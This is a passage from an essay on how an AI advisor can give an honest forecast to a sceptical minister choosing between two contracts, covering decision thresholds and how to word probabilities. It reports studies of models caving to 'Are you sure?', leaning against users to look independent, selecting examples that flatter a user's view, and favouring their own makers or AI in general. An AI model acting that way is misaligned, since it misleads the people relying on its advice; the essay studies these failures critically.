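The minister may respond to the 45% estimate by asking, "Are you sure?" The question contains no evidence about 2029, so the advisor should keep its estimate at 45%. Models often change their answers anyway. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites an experiment by Laban and colleagues in which this question could make models abandon correct answers.

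Repetition can bias the estimate in a way that is harder to notice. If the minister says "it's hype" five times and the assistant applies the ratio of 0.8 each time, the estimate falls to 21%, although the minister has added no information since the first remark. In a long argument, this could happen gradually, with no single change large enough to look like giving in.

Before revising, the assistant should ask itself, or the minister, what new evidence the challenge adds. If the minister says "My officials say it's impossible", the assistant should ask what the officials have seen. If they ran a tender and no supplier could meet the standard, that might have a likelihood ratio of 0.5. If the failed tender is also why the minister thinks AI is hype, the 0.5 replaces the 0.8, and the estimate is 29%. Using both ratios would count the tender twice and give 25%.

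None of these studies tested this step alone. The advisor also needs to check evidence that a user cites, because Bhalla and Gligorić report that Fanous and colleagues found rebuttals with citations were the most effective at changing models' answers.

### Disagreeing to look independent

An assistant can also shift its estimate away from the asker's view. If it would tell a neutral asker 45% but tells the sceptical minister 55%, it is treating the minister's doubt as evidence in favour of AI, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 to 1. The minister may be less likely to suspect this than sycophancy, because an assistant that disagrees appears independent.

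Claude Haiku 4.5 also leaned against the user's view in SWAY's debate questions. When users sounded certain, its score averaged −0.35, meaning it said "yes" less than half as often to users who were sure of yes as to users who were sure of no. Telling models not to be sycophantic made Claude Haiku and Claude Opus over-correct, and it made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic. Even the worked examples pushed Haiku further into disagreement.

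*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* points out that the usual scales can't show that a model has started to lean against the asker's view, because they measure only how much it gives way, with zero as the best score. The mirrored-asker test can show this, because the sceptic would then get a higher estimate than the enthusiast.

### What agreement does to the asker

Sycophancy would matter less if people discounted it. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to work out a hidden rule about sets of three numbers, starting from 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but many people guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and their confidence in it, then got another example from a chatbot based on GPT-5.1.

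| How the chatbot chose examples | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sets that fit the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instruction about examples | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The chatbot given no instruction had much the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. Its users rarely found the rule, yet they became slightly more confident. The task was abstract and users had nothing at stake, so the effect on a minister with settled views could be smaller or larger.

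The chatbot didn't need to state anything false to mislead people. Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that even a perfectly rational person will become too confident if they see examples selected to fit their view and believe the selection is fair. Suppose the minister is 60% sure that AI is hype, and that 80% of pilots fail if it is and 40% if it isn't. If the assistant picked three pilots at random and all three failed, each failure doubles the odds that AI is hype, and the minister should now be 92% sure. If the assistant looked for failures because the minister sounded sceptical, it could have found three whether or not AI is hype, so the minister should still be 60% sure. An assistant can therefore report its honest estimate of 45% and still mislead the minister through the examples it includes.

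In experiments by Rathje and colleagues, summarised by Batista and Griffiths, short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Participants also rated themselves as more intelligent afterwards. They judged the sycophantic replies to be better and were more willing to use the chatbot again, which gives developers a commercial reason to leave some sycophancy in.

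### The maker's interest in the answer

The company that makes the assistant also has a stake in the forecast. If the minister believes that AI will soon handle claims, the department is more likely to choose the shorter contract and buy AI later, perhaps from that company. Removing the minister's influence wouldn't remove bias from this stake, and the mirrored-asker test can't detect it, because it would raise the estimates given to both the sceptic and the enthusiast.

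Models seem to favour AI as a subject. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models for advice on investments, studies, careers and start-ups. AI appeared in 75% of the lists of five suggestions, usually in first place. That could be good advice, so the researchers also asked for salary estimates, which they could check against American government records. The models overestimated salaries in AI jobs by 11.0% and in closely matched other jobs by 3.5%. Changing only the job title to an AI one raised the estimate by about 10%, although the AI jobs in those pairs paid only 2.7% more. The lean towards AI appeared in all 11 models.

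The models could have picked up this lean from enthusiastic writing about AI, without any company intending it. The lean also doesn't show that they overestimate future progress. AI forecasters, like human ones, gave a very low probability to AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem in 2026. A model may overestimate what AI jobs pay while still underestimating what AI will be able to do.

Bias towards a model's own maker is easier to isolate, because researchers can change the company's name and keep everything else the same. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) did this with two forecasts. In one, a user considering investing in a named AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, their maker. GPT models showed no bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against its maker,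 Google.

The company's name could matter in the investor's question, because a model might have read it as asking about that company's own prospects. In the other forecast, the user showed the model a critic's post that tagged one company, then asked how likely *any* company was to reach human-level AI with language models. That wording ruled out the first reading, but Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 still favoured Anthropic.

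Disclosure didn't solve the problem. On the bubble question, the Claude models' reasoning often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely mentioned its effect on the number. On the other question, the reasoning mostly didn't mention a conflict. Betley and colleagues warn against using the results to rank companies because they developed their tests mainly on Claude models. They also describe many of the biases as small.

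*Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) found the same kind of bias in more companies' models, though not in forecasts. The study asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 unflattering news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were more lenient toward their own makers than toward the other companies. The study found no evidence of this bias in models from Alibaba, Meta or Google. The effect was largest for xAI, at 0.15 on a scale where 1 would mean total loyalty.

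The minister's question names no company, so swapping company names can't show whether the 45% is too high. A second opinion from another company's model helps only partly, since that company also sells AI. The assistant could instead re-estimate the probability after replacing "an AI system on sale" in the resolution criterion with "an automated system on sale". Every AI system is an automated system, so the probability for the automated version must be at least as high as for the AI version. If the assistant gives the AI version the higher number, the word "AI" is inflating its estimate.

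## When an uncertain forecast supports a firm recommendation

After allowing for the minister's doubts, the assistant puts the chance of an audited claims system by the end of 2029 at 40%. That forecast is very uncertain, but it can still support firm advice about the contracts, because someone can be confident in a choice without being confident about what will happen. For example, a council may be clearly right to grit its roads on a night with only a 30% chance of ice.

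### The cost-loss rule

Weather forecasters have used a simple model of such choices since the early twentieth century. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, describes someone who can pay a cost C for protection against bad weather or else risk a loss L. Protection costs C whatever the weather does. Going without it costs L if the bad weather comes, which has probability p, so the average cost is p × L. Protection is therefore cheaper on average when

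C < p × L, or p > C / L.

The ratio C / L is the decision threshold, the probability at which the better choice changes from one option to the other.

In the minister's case, the protection is the shorter contract, which costs 40 million more than the ten-year contract but avoids a loss of 200 million if a good system goes on sale by the deadline. The threshold is 40 / 200 = 0.20.

| Probability of the event | Average loss under the ten-year contract | Extra cost of the shorter contract | Cheaper on average |
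|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 30 million | 40 million | Ten-year, by 10 million |
| 0.28 | 56 million | 40 million | Shorter, by 16 million |
| 0.40 | 80 million | 40 million | Shorter, by 40 million |
| 0.62 | 124 million | 40 million | Shorter, by 84 million |

The plausible range for the outside estimate ran from 0.28 to 0.62, and the shorter contract is the better choice throughout. Lowering both ends for the minister's doubts gives 0.24 and 0.57, which doesn't change the advice. The assistant can therefore firmly recommend the shorter contract, even though the event probably won't happen. The minister should know before signing that there is a 60% chance the extra 40 million will buy nothing.

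The minister asked for a yes or no about the technology. The more likely answer is "no", but a one-word reply, though honest, would sound like a reason to sign the ten-year contract, which is the wrong choice.

The sycophantic estimate of 0.15 would reverse the advice. It makes the ten-year contract look 10 million cheaper, but if the real chance is 0.40, signing that contract costs the department 40 million more on average. A wrong estimate costs the department nothing if it stays on the same side of the threshold, since even 0.21 leads to the right contract. This also limits the harm from any bias towards AI in the assistant, because the bias would have to have doubled the estimate to change the recommendation.

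### Checking the other inputs

The 200 million loss figure deserves as much scrutiny as the probability. If the shorter contract avoided only half of that loss, the threshold would double to 0.40, equal to the estimated probability. At 0.28, the bottom of the outside range, the advice holds as long as the avoided loss is above about 143 million. The department's finance staff can probably check the avoided loss more easily than anyone can improve the forecast.

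The rule also assumes that the minister wants the lowest average cost. Someone who particularly fears a large loss will pay for protection at lower probabilities, and Richardson thinks most users are probably like this. Ministers may have the opposite fear, of headlines about 40 million spent for nothing. If this minister counts a wasted 40 million as though it were 80 million, the shorter contract is better when

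40p + 80(1 − p) < 200p,

so the threshold rises to one third. At 0.40 the shorter contract still wins, but at 0.28 it doesn't, and the advice is no longer firm. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report drafted mainly by language models under human direction, makes the general point that two people who accept the same forecast may choose differently, because their aims and limits differ. The assistant should therefore name the aim it has assumed, and let the minister correct it.

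### A closer decision, and the value of learning more

Suppose instead that the shorter contract costs 100 million more. The threshold becomes 100 / 200 = 0.50, which falls inside the range. At 0.40 the ten-year contract is cheaper by 20 million on average, but at 0.62 the shorter one is cheaper by 24 million. The assistant can say that it leans towards the ten-year contract, but a firm recommendation would be unjustified, even though the forecast is no more uncertain than before.

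More information is worth more in this closer case. It can be worth at most as much as a perfect test, which would show today whether the system will be on sale in time. With the test, at the original prices, the department would pay the extra 40 million only in the 40% of cases where it was needed, an average of 0.4 × 40 = 16 million. Without the test it pays 40 million every time, so the test is worth up to 24 million.

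No such test exists, but the department could run a pilot. Suppose a pilot succeeds 80% of the time if a system is on its way and 20% of the time if it isn't. Success would raise the estimate from 40% to 73%, and failure would lower it to 14%.

| | Shorter contract costs 40 million more | Shorter contract costs 100 million more |
|---|---|---|
| Decision threshold | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Better choice at 0.40 | Shorter | Ten-year |
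| Average cost of that choice | 40 million | 80 million |
| Most that a perfect test is worth | 24 million | 40 million |
| Most that the pilot is worth | 6.4 million | 20 million |

With the original prices, the pilot would change the department's choice of contract only if it failed. If waiting for the result would cost more than 6.4 million, in overtime or a higher price, the minister should sign the shorter contract now. In the closer case, "don't sign yet" could well be the best advice.

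Information that can't change the choice has no value for this decision. Evidence would need a likelihood ratio under 0.375 to bring an estimate of 40% below the 20% threshold. Even the confidential bids imagined earlier would only cut the outside estimate from 45% to 25%, so the minister would still choose the same contract. An assistant with limited time should therefore work out the threshold early and stop refining the forecast once the plausible range lies entirely on one side of it.

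### Whether models follow the rule

Language models don't reliably connect probabilities to advice in this way. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 240 decisions about health, money, careers and legal rights. They described the same odds either as the chance of a good outcome or as the chance of not getting it. The models could answer yes, no or uncertain, and changing the wording changed the answer in 32.4% of cases. Reversals between yes and no were rare, at 0.6%. In the most common change, a model answered uncertain when given the chance of success and no when given the chance of failure.

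The wording thus affected whether the models committed at all, and a minister hears commitment as firmness. In a follow-up with three of the models, Zhang and colleagues reduced the changes from 34% of cases to about 7% by stating both probabilities. An assistant can do the same by writing "40% yes, 60% no" before considering the contracts.

Giving a model an explicit threshold may not be enough. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models (2026)* compared the thresholds models were told to use with the ones their choices implied, and found that models often required a higher probability before acting when the action was described as placing a bet. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another (2026)* found that in medical diagnosis tasks, models' stated probabilities often didn't fully account for their choices, although the gap was small for the strongest models. It is safest for the assistant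 to show the multiplication, so the minister's officials can check that the recommendation follows from the probability.

### Should the adviser give a number at all?

The argument for always giving a probability is that every choice implies one. Signing the ten-year contract to save money makes sense only if the chance of the event is below 20%. An adviser who recommends signing but declines to give a probability is relying on an unstated assumption that the chance is below 20%.

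A probability also helps people who have different thresholds for acting. Richardson cites cost-loss ratios of 0.03 for drying raisins and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. In his analysis of five-day rain forecasts, a yes-or-no forecast did not help users with ratios below about 0.2 or above 0.6, while probabilities helped a much wider range of users. Similarly, two departments could receive the same 40% forecast and both be right to sign different contracts.

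This policy fails when little evidence supports the number and the decision depends heavily on it. *Agreeing on Robust Decisions* (Kalra, Hallegatte and colleagues, 2014) shows projections from the 1970s of American energy use in 2000. Forecasters extended a century-old relationship between energy use and economic output, but the 1973 oil shock led to large gains in efficiency, and nearly all the projections were far too high. Anyone who had planned power stations around those figures would have built too many.

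Adding a range helps only if the range is wide enough. Kalra and colleagues also report that American growth fell outside economists' 90% ranges in six of the 18 years from 1993 to 2010, about three times as often as it should have. The assistant's range for the claims system is also a judgment. If it is too narrow, the real chance could be below 0.20, so the firmness of the recommendation depends on how accurate that lower bound is.

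A more cautious policy is for the assistant to cite other people's forecasts and make none of its own. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, points out that predictions are often attempts to shape the future, and is uneasy about accurate forecasts coming from systems controlled by the world's most powerful companies. The RAND report recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. An outside forecaster can meet that standard, unlike an assistant made by an AI company, and may also have a public record that the minister can inspect.

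But the assistant has no outside forecast of this department's claims work to cite, so it would have to offer one about AI in general, which is a different question. Its choice of forecast could also sway the minister as much as a number of its own. The assistant would do better to cite outside forecasts for the parts they cover, such as the trend in AI's abilities, and label the remaining steps as its own estimate.

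Robert Lempert, a researcher at RAND, and colleagues object to basing advice on predictions when uncertainty is "deep". They call uncertainty deep when people don't know, or can't agree on, how the system works, how likely the outcomes are, or how much each outcome matters. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that advice based on predictions can then often undermine trust and hinder good decisions. Opponents of a policy can attack the forecast instead of the policy, even when the policy would be sound under many other forecasts.

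In their alternative, robust decision making, analysts start with the options and test each against many possible futures, without first agreeing on which futures are likely. They look for the conditions under which each option fails, and then for a choice that does reasonably well in most futures. At the claims office, a forecast would only prolong the argument, but this method could end it. An official who puts the chance at 25% and one who puts it at 70% can both choose the shorter contract without agreeing about AI.

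The method still uses some probabilities, as a study of the Port of Los Angeles shows. In *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions*, Sriver, Lempert and colleagues (2018) asked whether the port should strengthen a terminal against extreme flooding at its next upgrade, for 1% of the upgrade's cost. They ran 500 combinations of the factors they considered deeply uncertain, and strengthening paid for itself in 173 of them. Most of those 173 combined a rapid rise in sea level starting soon, a terminal that lasts more than 50 years, and larger short-term swings in the water level.

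Sriver and colleagues then calculated that strengthening would be worthwhile if that scenario had at least a 7% chance. They suggested that its chance might be below 7%, because it implied a rise of about two metres by 2100, at the high end of current projections. A conventional analysis using probabilities throughout led to similar recommendations. Both methods required a judgment about likelihood, but in the robust method it came later and covered only the futures that mattered to the decision.

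Avoiding probabilities fails when one of the futures is very unlikely. A common rule for choosing without them is to minimise the largest possible regret, which is the difference between what a choice costs and what the best choice would have cost. If no system arrives, the shorter contract has a regret of 40 million. If one does arrive, the ten-year contract has a regret of 200 − 40 = 160 million. Under this rule the minister would choose the shorter contract even if the chance of a system were 1%, when the ten-year contract would be 38 million cheaper on average. The RAND report warns of the same problem on a larger scale, since a possible catastrophe can be used to justify almost any amount of precautionary spending.

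The assistant should give the minister the number, because the choice depends only on whether the chance is above 20%, and the evidence is good enough to tell. Like the robust method, it can start by asking what would make each contract a mistake. If the evidence were too thin to show which side of 20% the chance falls on, the assistant should say so and still give the threshold, so that the minister at least knows what the choice depends on.

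Harford also argues that leaders who are simply handed a number miss the thinking that goes into making it. Showing the threshold partly addresses this, since the department's officials can replace the 40% or the 200 million with their own figures and see whether the advice changes.

### Questioning the decision

So far the assistant has accepted that the minister must choose between two contracts. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) suggests that an assistant should sometimes challenge that kind of premise. The note presents four scenarios, describes the advice an AI should give in each, and compares that advice with answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

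| Who asks | The decision | Verdict on the assistants |
|---|---|---|
| The head of a leading AI company | Whether to pause development after worrying test results | Fairly bad: detailed strategic analysis that rarely challenged the process or pointed out biases |
| A senator's aide | Which two or three health bills to prioritise | A couple mentioned the value of a pandemic bill, but only in passing |
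| An OpenAI executive | How to divide computing power among four teams | Too opinionated and too absorbed in the details |
| A product manager | What to do next in a career | Acceptable, but should have explored the person's reasons more |

In the two AI company scenarios, the author wanted the assistants to ask whether the person should be deciding so quickly, alone, or with so little information. The assistants mostly analysed the question as posed, even when they could have recognised that they lacked the context to analyse it well.

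The note turns this into draft rules for AI developers. An assistant should act as an adviser and leave the decision to the user. It should point out options the user has missed, and question the process more readily when the stakes are high. It should raise ethical considerations openly as a separate point, without pretending they answer the question. It should disagree directly, give a reason and move on. But if the user wants a recommendation and has given enough context, it should make one. It should consider whether the user would be grateful, now or in hindsight, when deciding whether to reframe a question.

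This is weak evidence about how assistants behave. The author spent "a couple of days" on the work and calls the conclusions "very tentative". One person devised the scenarios, wrote the ideal answers and judged the replies, without testing whether the preferred advice led to better decisions. The models have also changed since April. The rules are more useful as a proposal than as evidence, though the author acknowledges that constant questioning would annoy people.

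The test of gratitude is hard to apply in advance. A more practical test is whether some plausible answer to a question about the process would change the recommendation. For example, the minister has described two contracts, but the supplier might be willing to add a clause to the ten-year contract, for 15 million, that lets the department leave without penalty once a good system is on sale. If the clause avoids the same 200 million loss, this third option beats the shorter contract by 25 million whatever happens. That is slightly more than the 24 million that perfect knowledge of the future would be worth. The assistant needs to ask only one question to find out whether the supplier would add the clause.

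Other questions would only delay the answer. If the assistant asks whether the minister has consulted enough people but can't say what those people might know that would change the choice, it is avoiding the question. The same goes for a general reminder that the future is uncertain. Even when a question is useful, the assistant can give its advice first. It can recommend the shorter contract over the ten-year one as currently written, then ask whether the supplier would sell an exit clause.

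In Forethought's scenario with the OpenAI executive, the ideal reply first asks whether the executive could change how the company makes the decision. The executive answers that the meeting is already scheduled and there is no time for a longer process. The assistant accepts this and says which team it would favour and which values that view rests on. If a minister has heard the question about the exit clause and still wants to choose between the two contracts today, the advisor should likewise say which contract it would favour and explain the values behind that view.

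## Wording the answer for someone who wants certainty

The assistant now has to give a firm recommendation (the shorter contract) and an uncertain forecast (40%) to a minister who asked for a yes or no. Advisers often fear that a leader will think less of them if they admit uncertainty. Experiments partly support this fear. Listeners marked down advisers who sounded unsure of themselves, but they didn't mind advice that gave a probability.

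### How listeners react to uncertain advice

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, ran three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisers who gave the chance that each stock in a series would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, and the other was overconfident and gave more extreme probabilities. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three. Stone said in a Wake Forest University announcement that people think a more confident adviser has been right more often, "even when that is not the case".

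Both advisers gave probabilities, so the students weren't choosing certainty over doubt. In the software-project example, they would have tended to prefer forecaster C, who gave a 95% chance of finishing on time to projects that did so only 60% of the time.

*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies, with 4,806 people in total, that tested the adviser's manner separately from the advice itself. In the first six, people read advice based on betting odds, then predicted the results of that day's basketball or baseball games, with a bonus for being right. The advice varied in whether it began with "I am not sure, but" and in whether it gave a flat prediction, a probability or a range. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) and an economist's blog post, *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain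 advice* (2022), report how people rated each wording.

| Wording | Rating compared with a plain "The Cubs will win" |
|---|---|
| "I am not sure, but…" | Lower |
| "There is a 57% chance…" | Higher |
| "There is about a 57% chance…" | Higher |
| "I am X% confident that…" | The same |
| "The Cubs are more likely to win" | No lower |
| "The Cubs will probably win" | Lower |

People were also no less likely to follow the uncertain advice. When they had to choose between two advisers, 82.4% picked the second if that adviser gave an approximate chance and the first gave a flat prediction. When the advisers swapped roles, 16.2% did.

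An adviser who wants to be liked therefore has little reason to claim certainty, but may have some reason to present a 60% chance as 90%. Research that Gaertig and Simmons cite suggests that people prefer overconfident advisers mainly when they can't easily check who was right, and the minister can't check until 2030. However, Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that people who think reflectively saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones.

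A minister who thinks the answer is obvious may have less patience with a percentage than sports fans, who already know that games are uncertain. Still, the results are a good reason to give the number without apologizing for the uncertainty. "There is about a 40% chance" should be better received than "I'm not sure, but it probably won't happen", which combines the two wordings that people liked least.

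Adding a range also seems to make people slightly more likely to accept a forecast. In *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023), 17,615 people in 12 studies made a prediction and then saw a best guess from a statistical model or a human adviser. Some saw only the guess, such as 45 points in a football game. Others also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In the sports studies, people were about three percentage points more likely to adopt the guess when it came with a range. But the effect didn't depend on how good the advice was, so an assistant could make a bad forecast more persuasive by inventing a range.

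### How users react to an AI's stated confidence

Stated confidence has had less effect when it came from a chatbot. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or a drug dose. Some screenshots marked the answer as high or low confidence, in words or as "85%" or "30%". On average, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 and low-confidence answers at 3.62, a small gap of about a sixth of a standard deviation. Percentages also received the lowest initial trust of any indicator, though the differences were small.

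In the sports studies, by contrast, percentages did well, most likely because they described the event itself. A 57% chance that the Cubs will win is about a game, whereas a "30%" under a drug dose is about the chatbot's own answer, and the reader may wonder why it gave that answer at all. Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight users, who variously took "confidence" to mean the chance that the answer was right, the share of it that was right, how closely it followed its source, or proof that the chatbot had already checked. The assistant can avoid most of this confusion by attaching the number to the event ("a 40% chance that…") and not using the word "confidence".

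When participants learned that an answer was wrong, their trust in the chatbot fell further if it had shown high confidence. A flat "no" to the minister would show high confidence, and it has a 40% chance of being wrong.

An AI's stated certainty can also make people more confident in their own decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated that confidence at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. A minister who hears a confident "no" may therefore sign the ten-year contract with less hesitation and fewer questions.

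General hedging doesn't solve the problem. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier work in which hedging made people accept less of an AI's advice without making their decisions more accurate, because they discounted right and wrong answers alike. More precise warnings have had mixed results. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a single uncertainty rating for the whole answer made people less sure of their own final answers, while ratings on individual words or word fragments made them agree with the AI more often without helping them find its errors. None of these experiments tested forecasts or told people what the uncertainty meant for a decision they faced. The assistant can explain this to the minister because it knows the two contracts and the threshold.

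### What readers hear in words like "likely"

Different people hear different probabilities in words such as "likely", which makes these words a poor compromise between a percentage and a verdict. *Words of Estimative Probability* (Kent, 1964) describes how American intelligence analysts discovered this. In March 1951, Sherman Kent and his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked what odds they had meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members. The lowest answer was 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20, although they had all agreed to the same sentence.

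Ten years later, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that Cuban exiles could overthrow Fidel Castro at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in a written report that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Kennedy approved the invasion at the Bay of Pigs. According to *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018), the report's author meant "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable.

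Some probability words are safer to use because readers agree more on what they mean. A CIA survey by Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement about "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement about other terms. "Possible" is an especially bad choice because some people take it to mean a chance near zero and others a chance near 50%, as Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) note in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*.

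Petridis and colleagues also asked 19 language models to assign probabilities to 11 such words. The models ranked the words in the same order as people, but gave most of them higher probabilities. For "possible", the models averaged about 51% and people about 37%. If an assistant chooses words by the same scale, people will tend to hear a lower probability than the assistant estimated. That error would push the sceptical minister towards the ten-year contract.

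Kent's remedy was to give each phrase a fixed meaning. American intelligence agencies now do this under ICD 203, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The directive, *Analytic Standards* (2015), sets out seven bands of probability.

| Probability | Term | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
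| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

The minister's 40% is "unlikely" on this scale. That band happens to start at 20%, the decision threshold, so anyone who knew the directive would see that "unlikely" still favours the shorter contract. A minister who didn't know it would probably hear a reason to sign for ten years. Kent warned in a footnote that when an important event has a 30% chance, "unlikely" will sound much more negative than the writer intends.

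The bands can also exaggerate small differences. The estimate before the minister's doubts was 45%, on the border between "unlikely" and "roughly even chance". A five-point shift could therefore change the term without affecting the choice of contract.

### How much accuracy rounding loses

Friedman and colleagues measured how much accuracy forecasters lose by using categories instead of numbers. They took 888,328 forecasts from a tournament on world politics, rounded each one to the middle of its category, and compared the Brier scores before and after. The table shows the average increase in Brier score, so larger numbers mean a greater loss of accuracy.

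| Categories | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| ICD 203's seven bands | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal bands | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Three (low, moderate or high confidence) | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| Two (such as "we judge that" something is so) | 31.4% | 562.0% |

The superforecasters' median loss with two categories was 142%. Their percentages are so large partly because their scores were often close to zero, so even a small increase was large in proportion to the score. Most of their loss came from extreme forecasts. With seven equal bands, their scores worsened by an average of 86% for forecasts of 14% or less, but by only 7% for forecasts between 29% and 42%.

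Rounding the minister's 40% would therefore lose little accuracy. If the true chance is 40%, a forecast of 40% has an expected Brier score of 0.24. Rounding it to 32.5%, the middle of the "unlikely" band, worsens the score to about 0.246. A flat "no", counted as 0%, worsens it to 0.40. The word "unlikely" is much more accurate than a flat "no", as long as the reader knows which band it stands for.

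A former analyst in The Cipher Brief objects that nobody can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points, and that the directive makes analysts draw needlessly fine distinctions. This is nearly right for ordinary forecasters, whose accuracy fell by less than 1% when their forecasts were rounded to the directive's bands. Friedman and colleagues also studied forecasts made 76 days ahead on average, and finer distinctions may be worth less three years ahead. But the minister needs the number mainly to compare it with 20%, and "about 40%" is precise enough for that without implying that anyone can tell 39% from 41%.

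### The chance of the event and the evidence behind it

A probability doesn't show how good the evidence for it is. Friedman and colleagues give the example of a fair coin, which has a 50% chance of landing heads. Most people would state that figure with high confidence. The 40% for the claims system is much less secure, mainly because it includes a rough guess about suppliers.

If the minister has to sign today, the 40% matters most. The quality of the evidence matters more if the minister could wait, because it shows how far the estimate might move. The pilot described earlier would move the claims estimate to 73% or 14%, while no research will change the coin's 50%.

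An adviser who combines likelihood and confidence in one phrase can confuse readers. "I have moderate confidence that it's unlikely" could mean a 30% chance based on patchy evidence, or a chance close to 50%. ODNI therefore bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The rule hasn't fully solved the problem. In 2017, American agencies reported that Russia's president had interfered in the 2016 election to help Donald Trump. The CIA and FBI had "high confidence" in this, and the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". As Friedman and colleagues point out, the key judgments used none of the official terms for likelihood. Readers couldn't tell whether the National Security Agency thought the claim was less probable or the evidence was weaker.

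A research paper from the National Intelligence University adds that the directive never defined confidence levels, so analysts have struggled to apply them. An assistant doesn't need such levels. It can give the probability in one sentence and describe the evidence in the next:

> There is about a 40% chance. We have good data on how fast AI is improving, but I found very little on how long suppliers take to pass an audit, so this figure could change a lot.

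Taking the minister's doubts into account, the plausible range is 24% to 57%. A minister who hears only those two numbers may conclude that the assistant has no idea. The assistant would be more useful if it said that even 24% is above the 20% at which the shorter contract pays for itself.

### Four answers for the minister

The assistant should give its recommendation first, then the probability, the main reason, what would change its mind, and a date to revisit the question. ODNI sets similar rules for analysts, who must put the main message up front, state the assumptions their argument depends on, and name signs that would change their judgment.

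The recommendation comes first because a busy minister may stop reading there. "Sign the shorter contract" is enough for the department to make the better choice, but a minister who reads only "40%" could easily round it down to "no" and sign the wrong contract.

Here are three answers that fail.

| Kind of answer | What the assistant writes | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Flat verdict | "No. AI won't be doing most of your claims work by the end of 2029." | It hides a 40% chance of being wrong and points to the ten-year contract |
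| Empty hedge | "It's possible, but much will depend on the technology, regulation and your staff. You may want to keep your options open." | It fits a 5% chance and a 90% chance equally well |
| Agreeable answer | "You're right to be sceptical. Vendors have promised this for years, and plenty of pilots have failed. I wouldn't plan around it." | Each fact may be true, but the assistant picked them to suit the minister |

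Kent would have recognised the empty hedge. When leaders demanded estimates that analysts couldn't make, the analysts sometimes wrote that something would probably continue "if … and if …", without saying how likely those conditions were. The assistant has an estimate, so it has less excuse for leaving the likelihood out.

A good answer takes about 100 words:

> I recommend signing the shorter contract. I think there's about a 40% chance that an audited AI system able to handle most of your standard claims will be on sale by the end of 2029, or 45% before allowing for your doubts. That's less likely than not, but the shorter contract is worth the extra 40 million if the chance is above 20%. The technology should be ready. I'm less sure that a supplier can get a product through an audit in time, and I found little evidence about that. I'd change my advice if the law barred automated decisions,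 or if leaving early would save less than 100 million. I suggest reviewing the forecast in June 2028.

The 100 million figure is the break-even point at a 40% chance. The review date comes from the trend. At the faster pace, AI would be able to do the work by May 2028, so by June the department should know whether suppliers will have much time left to build and audit a product.

"I put the chance at 40%" may be slightly less persuasive than "the chance is 40%". *“I am certain” is less credible than “It is certain”* (2024) reports a similar difference for statements of certainty. But Kent disliked words such as "apparently" and "reportedly" because they conceal who is making the judgment, and he wanted each estimate to be "unmistakably ours". Showing whose judgment it is matters even more for an assistant whose maker sells AI. The minister should know that the 40% is the assistant's own estimate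 and not an official statistic.

The minister might reasonably find even this answer too long. The first three sentences would be enough, as long as the assistant keeps the number and gives the rest when asked.

### When the minister insists on yes or no

Suppose the minister replies, "I asked for yes or no." The assistant can give the likelier side:

> More likely not, but plan for it. The chance is still about 40%, so the shorter contract is still the better choice.

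This answers the question without changing the forecast. The minister's demand, like "Are you sure?", adds no evidence. It shows only that the first answer was too long, so the assistant can give a shorter answer with the same level of certainty.

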